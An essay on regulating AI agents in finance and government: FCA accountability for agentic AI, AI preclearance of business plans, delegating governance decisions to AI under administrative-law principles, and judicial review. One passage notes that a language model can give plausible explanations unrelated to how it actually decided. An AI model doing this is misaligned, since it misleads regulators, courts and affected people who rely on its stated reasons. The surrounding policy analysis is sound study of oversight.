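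In November 2026, the FCA told firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms also have to show that they understand how much freedom the system has and what risks it creates. A bank therefore can't defend a decision only by saying that its vendor's agent approved it. The FCA also says on its page about AI that it prefers principles and outcomes to detailed rules, which gives it more room to look beyond whether a firm passed an automated check.

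Applying that position may become harder. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation assumes managers can foresee and control the risks of their business, while an autonomous agent may act unpredictably and its developer may know things about it that the bank does not. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate developers and other suppliers. The consultancy Jaywing notes that the Mills Review does not say whether an AI system's records of its own decisions can prove that a firm treated its customers fairly.

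There is no sign so far that the FCA treats passing an agent's check as compliance. Its statements suggest the opposite, so official drift remains a prediction. The risk would rise if the FCA's agents read records written by firms' agents and neither side regularly compared those records with what happened to customers. Complaints and customer interviews would provide evidence that doesn't come from the firms' agents.

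### Asking a machine for permission

In *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), John Nay, who founded Norm Ai, and Troy Paredes, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, propose letting companies consult a regulator's AI agent before they act. A business would submit its plan to the agent, which within minutes might approve it, ask for more information, suggest changes or refer an uncertain case to a person. This could help a small company that can't afford a lawyer and might otherwise drop a legal product.

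As with other compliance agents, a company could keep revising the description of its plans until it passed. Regulators could look for companies whose descriptions changed while their plans did not. But O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's agents could keep such business information from human staff unless a dispute arose. That would make companies more willing to ask for advice but make repeated attempts harder to notice.

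How much official drift this caused would depend on whether an approval bound the regulator. The US Internal Revenue Service already has an online assistant that asks taxpayers questions and tells them how the law applies. Blank and Osofsky, in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), found that such tools sometimes give simpler answers than the law does, and that taxpayers can't rely on them if the agency later disagrees. The agency can therefore still apply the actual law, but taxpayers who follow the tool's advice bear the risk of its mistakes. Binding approvals would protect companies that relied on them, but a mistake by the agent would become the rule for everyone it had wrongly approved.

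Preclearance by an AI agent is still a proposal, and the drift it might cause is a prediction. A regulator could limit any damage by making approvals expire and by reserving the right to withdraw an approval for future conduct without punishing a company for what it had already done.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses American administrative law to suggest how people might delegate decisions about governing AI to AI systems. The examples concern AI companies and their regulators, but the paper's conditions for delegation could also apply to compliance agents.

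Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and Caputo would require something similar for an AI system. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need to stay with people or get much closer human supervision. Agencies must also consider the evidence, give their real reasons and let affected people comment on proposed rules. Caputo applies these ideas to a company deciding how capable a model can become before it needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research and propose the threshold under clear instructions, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

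Requiring reasons is harder when the decision comes from a language model. Reed and colleagues point out that a model can produce a plausible explanation that may have no connection with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings will eventually make models easier to examine than human officials. Until then, regulators could check a model's explanations by changing one fact at a time and seeing how the answer changes, as an expert witness could in court.

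Courts may resist decisions whose reasoning they can't follow. Newhouse (2026) reports a concern that a judge could not tell whether an agency that used advanced AI had done the reasoning the law requires. Since the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If an agency adopted its software's interpretation of a law, a court could reject that interpretation, as Australia's Federal Court did.

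But a court can do this only if someone brings a case, and other people have to hear about the result to benefit from it. In rulings against Robodebt in 2017, Carney explained clearly why averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most people who received the same kind of letter had no way to know that a tribunal member had already rejected the method behind it.
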